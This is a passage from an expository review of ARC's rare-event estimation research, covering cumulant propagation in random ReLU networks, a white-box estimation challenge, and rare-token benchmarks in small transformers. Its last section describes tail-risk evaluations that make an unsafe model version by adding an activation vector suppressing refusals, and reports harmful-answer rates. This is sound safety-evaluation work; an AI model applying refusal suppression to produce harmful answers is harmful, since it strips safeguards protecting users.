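The Gaussian case already reduces computation by the full factor of n relative to sampling. Sampling needs about n² runs, or n⁴ operations in total, to bring the mean squared error down to order 1/n². Covariance propagation needs about n³ operations to reach the same error. One run of the network takes roughly 2n²L FLOPs, so covariance propagation uses about as many FLOPs as 3.5n runs, or 900 runs at width 256.

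With a single hidden layer, the estimated averages are exact, because any weighted sum of the Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian. Errors first appear at the second hidden layer, whose neurons receive sums of ReLU outputs. The Gaussian method has no random error that more compute could average away, so at a given width the only way to reduce these errors is to track more cumulants. Going from K = 2 to K = 3 is attractive in wide, shallow networks, because the compute required still grows as n³ while the error falls as 1/n³.

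Wright and colleagues' 2024 covariance formula is a special case of the formula that Wu and colleagues use for cumulants of any order. Kuang and Lin's 2026 paper on Gaussian moment matching also propagates covariances, but computes those between different neurons exactly. According to Wu and colleagues' error analysis, this extra precision would make very little difference in wide random networks.

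### Measured accuracy

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with five random draws of the weights for each configuration. Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. In networks with 4 hidden layers, the error fell as 1/nᴷ once the width n was large, as the theory predicts.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized algorithms had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of FLOPs. With 4 hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower. With 8, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

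These comparisons are based on FLOPs, and the advantage is smaller in running time. The current code often does worse than sampling on that measure, though it still does better with 2 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a small share of operations that run inefficiently in Python, and they expect better code to fix most of the problem.

### The rare-event test

For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3, which varies between neurons because their weights differ. The networks had width 256 and 4 hidden layers, counting the threshold as the last. The researchers grouped the results by true probability, with one group for each power of ten, and compared the factorized algorithm at K = 3 with four baselines:

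- Monte Carlo sampling with 5,695 runs, which took a similar number of FLOPs
- a plain Gaussian with its mean and variance measured from samples
- a correction to that Gaussian using a third-order cumulant, also measured from samples
- an estimate of zero every time, which always has a relative error of 100%

With N = 5,695 runs, 1/N is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million. It outperformed all the baselines until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N, around two in a hundred million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

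For probabilities below 1/5,695, cumulant propagation did best. The sampled third-order correction came second, the plain Gaussian third, always estimating zero fourth, and ordinary sampling last. Ordinary sampling did worse than zero because a single hit produces an estimate far above the true value. The plain Gaussian beat zero, so it gave some information about events that sampling would usually miss, but neither it nor a propagated Gaussian did as well as the third-order methods. Cumulant propagation's lead over the sampled correction suggests that it computed the third-order cumulants more accurately than sampling did.

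This result is impressive for so little compute, but ARC would like to estimate much smaller probabilities. One in a trillion would be far below the range where the K = 3 algorithm does better than guessing zero. Higher orders would allow estimates of smaller probabilities, but the compute they need rises quickly with K.

### Deep and narrow networks

Sampling is equally accurate at any depth, but cumulant propagation gets less accurate in deeper networks because errors build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth multiplies this bound by 4 at K = 2 and by 16 at K = 4. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit.

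In 2026, ARC invited outsiders to improve on its estimates. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's methods "break down as the depth grows", and asks for better estimates of the average outputs of random ReLU networks under a fixed compute budget. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The networks in the first phase had a width of 256 and 32 layers, and variations on sampling tended to do best, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, the organisers changed the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64, which is the ratio in the paper's networks with 4 hidden layers.

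One contestant collected the published findings from the first phase in *A technique census of Phase 1*, with help from a language model. The survey is less reliable than the paper because it draws on contestants' own write-ups, but it gives figures for much deeper networks. With 32 layers, the mean squared error of Gaussian propagation was about 40 times that of ordinary sampling. The benefit of tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32.

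Much of the Gaussian error was systematic. Multiplying the final estimates by 0.992 cut the mean squared error by about a factor of three, which matched the accuracy of full third-order propagation at this depth and used 500 times less computation. Nobody has derived the 0.992 from theory. The small errors from the 32 layers may accumulate because these random networks pass an error in the means from one layer to the next at almost full strength.

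Several teams found that the Gaussian approximation worked better as an aid to sampling than as a replacement for it. One team used it to identify neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, so it could focus its sampling on the uncertain ones. Another used a Gaussian estimate at the sixth layer to cancel some of the random error in its samples, which reduced the variance by a factor of 2.4.

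Narrow networks are also difficult, because the higher cumulants shrink only when there are many neurons to average over. Wu and colleagues found that raising K could make the estimate worse at small widths. It is an open question whether any mechanistic method can match sampling if the width stays fixed while the required accuracy keeps increasing.

### From random weights to trained ones

Wu and colleagues made a small attempt at training with these estimates, which they call mechanistic distillation. They started with two random networks, a "teacher" with hidden layers of 16 neurons and a "student" with hidden layers of 8, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Both had 4 hidden layers. Ordinary training estimates the gap between the two networks from a batch of random inputs. Mechanistic distillation uses covariance propagation (K = 2), treating the two networks as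 one larger network in which both halves receive the same input. If A is an output of the teacher and B the matching output of the student, the quantity to minimise is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

and covariance propagation estimates every term on the right.

The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training at a similar number of FLOPs per step. One possible reason is that its weights stopped being random as training went on. Another is that the errors in a Gaussian estimate are systematic, so they add up over many steps, whereas random errors from different batches partly cancel.

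In a trained network, a few particular high-order cumulants can matter much more than the low-order ones. The Alignment Research Center suspects that its estimator will need "advice" about which of them to track, and that this advice will need updating after every training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Finished weights could in principle be just as unreadable, so watching the training process may be unavoidable.

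Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a random part and a structured part, which training has selected because it lowers the loss. They take the idea from Terence Tao's work on structure and randomness in mathematics. In ARC's version, the advice would describe a new probability distribution for the weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical draw from it. An estimator that works for typical draws might then work for the trained network too. ARC does not think this works quite as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The structure that matters may then be in the scrambled result, and a description of the original weights could miss it.

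ARC has no worked example of the structured part yet. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that there is not "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that ARC fully understands, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also been studying very small trained networks. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest one ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also made a serious effort to understand the next larger one, which has 432 parameters, but does not yet fully understand it.

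## Tests on trained language models

Wu and Hilton tested a Gaussian fit on trained language models in October 2024, for a paper at the ICLR 2025 conference. Their method was the closest equivalent to the plain Gaussian fitted to samples in random networks, but it gave almost no information about events too rare to sample, while the plain Gaussian gave some. They fitted the Gaussian at the very end of the model and did not carry it through the layers, so the result is only indirect evidence about covariance propagation.

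### The benchmark

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and at temperature 0 it outputs the token with the highest logit. Wu and Hilton picked a target token and asked how often a random input makes the model output it.

The tests used three transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each had 512 activations per position and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code ending in a colon, and English words. Each token in an input was independent of the others, so most of the text was gibberish. The researchers developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

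The researchers estimated the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. In two cases there were fewer than 256 such tokens, so they used all of them. Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so ordinary sampling would miss most of the targets. The estimates of the true probabilities are also imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up about four times in 2³² runs, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* gives the resulting standard error as 48%.

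Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss is zero when q equals p and depends only on the ratio between them. Squared error would be a poor choice because it would penalize an estimate of 10⁻⁷ for a true probability of 10⁻⁹ about as much as a 1% error on a probability of 10⁻⁵. The Itakura–Saito loss also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

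Several of the methods often return an estimate of zero, which has infinite loss. The researchers therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and distribution. To limit overfitting, they scored each token using values fitted to the other tokens.

### The four methods

Two of the methods are forms of activation extrapolation. Gaussian Logit Difference is the simpler one, and Wu and Hilton intended it as a baseline. It takes the target's logit minus the largest logit, which reaches zero only when the model outputs the target. The researchers measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this difference from samples. The natural estimate would be the probability that a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation exceeds zero, but they used

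exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

which has the shape of a Gaussian tail and four fitted parameters, a, b, c and ε.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the presumption of independence without assuming a Gaussian distribution. It works on the final activation vector, from which the model computes its logits.

1. Collect n sampled vectors and rescale them so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
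2. Split each vector into the part along one chosen direction and everything else.
3. Treat the two parts as independent, and combine every first part with every second part. This turns n samples into n² artificial ones, or 4.3 billion from 65,536.
4. Report the fraction of artificial vectors for which the target has the highest logit. Sorting the first parts makes it possible to count these without checking every pair.

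The gain from recombining depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the rare output. If the output depends on only one part, recombining adds nothing. If both parts are Gaussian and contribute equally, the number of samples needed for an output with probability p falls from about 1/p to about 1/√p. For a one-in-a-billion output, that is a drop from a billion samples to around 32,000. Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest rescaled vector that makes the model output the target.

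The other two methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats each position separately and gives more probability to tokens that raise the target's logit. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high target logit, so it can pick up interactions between tokens.

### The ranking

The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight distributions. The constant is the best single guess for all tokens and serves as a proxy for ordinary sampling.

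| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Gaussian's loss was only 3% to 5% lower than the constant's, and in 2 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution it was higher. Quadratic Logit Decomposition's loss was 32% lower than the constant's in the smallest model but only 18% lower in the largest, where it was higher than the Gaussian's on three of the eight distributions. MHIS was the only method that did not get worse from the 1-layer model to the 4-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

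They also scored the methods by squared error in the logarithm of the probability, which is easier to interpret. In the 4-layer model, the typical error was a factor of about 14 for the constant, 12 for the Gaussian, 9 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 5 for MHIS. None of these is precise, and the Gaussian is only slightly better than the constant.

### Are the final activations Gaussian?

The Gaussian estimates were poor even though the fitted parameters could correct for a tail that was consistently too thin or too thick. The number of standard deviations between the mean and zero evidently gave little information about which tokens were rarer.

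The difference between the target's logit and the largest logit would generally not be Gaussian even if the logits were jointly Gaussian, because the largest of many logits has a lopsided distribution. A non-Gaussian difference therefore does not show that the activations are far from Gaussian. A fairer test would fit a Gaussian to the activations and keep the exact condition that the target's logit must be the highest.

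Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are independent. If the activations were jointly Gaussian, this assumption would hold, and the estimate would approach the right answer as the number of samples grew. When Wu and Hilton used many more samples, the estimate improved for a while and then levelled off, still less accurate than importance sampling. They attribute this to the independence assumption. If they are right, the activations are not jointly Gaussian.

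*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis by the 2024 paper's first author, Gabriel Wu, describes a more direct attempt. Wu replaced one of the two parts with a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. This can give a positive estimate even when none of the artificial samples produces the rare behaviour, but it did worse than the original method.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* most directly compares a Gaussian with an alternative, Student's t-distribution, which is a bell curve with heavier tails. Its method fits one of these distributions to the rescaled final activations, then estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. Each stage keeps the 40% of simulated activations closest to producing the target and varies them to replace the rest. About 23 stages are enough to reach a probability of one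 in a billion. In tuning runs on more common tokens, the Gaussian's loss was typically about five times higher than the t-distribution's.

The researchers also tested 12 rare tokens from each of three input distributions in the 2-layer model. On hexadecimal strings, 92% of the Gaussian estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with none of the estimates that used the heaviest-tailed t-distribution. On the other two input distributions, the choice between a Gaussian and a t-distribution made little difference. Heavy tails may not fully explain the result on hexadecimal strings. As the algorithm is written, the heaviest-tailed t-distribution has a variance of 3, while the rescaled activations have a variance of 1, and a wider Gaussian would also have produced higher estimates.

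### Carrying a Gaussian through a transformer

All of these tests fit a distribution to samples from the end of the network. Wu and Hilton tried methods based on covariance propagation early in the project, but left them out of the paper. Wu explains in the thesis that they performed poorly because the true activations were "highly non-Gaussian", especially when the input distribution covered only a small number of points. Wu gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how badly the methods did or whether a better version could have worked.

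Wu had more success with a mixture of Gaussians, in much smaller networks. Their task was to find the position of the second-largest number in a short list of random numbers. Each ReLU divides the inputs into those that turn it on and those that leave it off. Wu's estimator approximates each group with its own Gaussian and drops the least likely groups to limit their number. It can therefore represent the sharp corner in a ReLU, which a single Gaussian smooths over.

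Wu used the estimator's prediction of a network's accuracy as a training objective. The resulting networks were often more accurate than ones trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, although some sampling-based objectives did even better. The result is encouraging for Gaussian methods, but the inputs were Gaussian, and the estimator predicted accuracy rather than the probability of a rare event.

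### The same benchmark without fitted adjustments

Importance sampling's first place in the 2024 ranking has not held up well. The fitted constant b replaced estimates of zero with reasonable values, but choosing b required the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison on the same models and distributions without such adjustments. It uses a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and fixes a bug in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

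The two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Under a loss function that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, the average loss for the 4-layer model was 28 for the new staged method, 47 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, 380 for MHIS and 707 for ITGIS. The gap between the importance sampling methods and the other two depends partly on the penalty chosen for estimates of zero. When the loss function penalised underestimates more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition had the lowest loss because it tends to overestimate. The staged method needed 800 to 1,000 times as much computation per token as Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

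The researchers did not rerun Gaussian Logit Difference, so the new comparison gives no evidence that it works better than earlier tests found. But on this benchmark, the broader conclusion that searching for inputs works better than modelling activations now depends on how the estimates are scored.

### When nobody can find a triggering input

Despite the 2024 ranking, ARC did not give up on modelling activations. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, its post about the paper, points out that importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the bits as independent coin tosses gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

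This is a good argument against relying on search alone. In the repeated benchmark, the search failed for many tokens even in transformers with at most four layers. It is a weaker argument for the independence assumption, because a hash function is designed to have no patterns that would make the assumption wrong. A trained network might use the same hash twice, and then the assumption could fail badly, as in Read's counterexample.

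Another reason ARC prefers activation extrapolation is that it could provide new ways to make a behaviour rarer. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate, by contrast, is essentially adversarial training, which developers already do. ARC acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten the two it tested, but it did not implement them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

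### Larger language models

Most later work on rare outputs has used importance sampling instead of Gaussian approximations, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which describes the field as still at an early stage. Much of the newer work also fixes the input and estimates how often the model's random outputs are harmful, whereas Wu and Hilton drew random inputs for a model whose output was determined by the input.

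Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this for five models trained to refuse harmful requests, using 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

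To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that discourages refusals. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Harmless answers get a weight of zero, and the average weight estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. This method, called importance sampling, generally matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling, but changes the model's parameters instead of its activations.

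Angell and colleagues report some estimates that are far too small for them to check. For one request, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 at 5 × 10⁻¹², and rewording the request raised the estimate to about 1 in 700. Their benchmark of 10,000 ordinary samples is unreliable even for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method also depends on another model to recognise harmful answers, and it counts only those that the unsafe version produces. If adding the vector does not bring out a behaviour, the estimate will be zero, even if that behaviour might be common on a different input.
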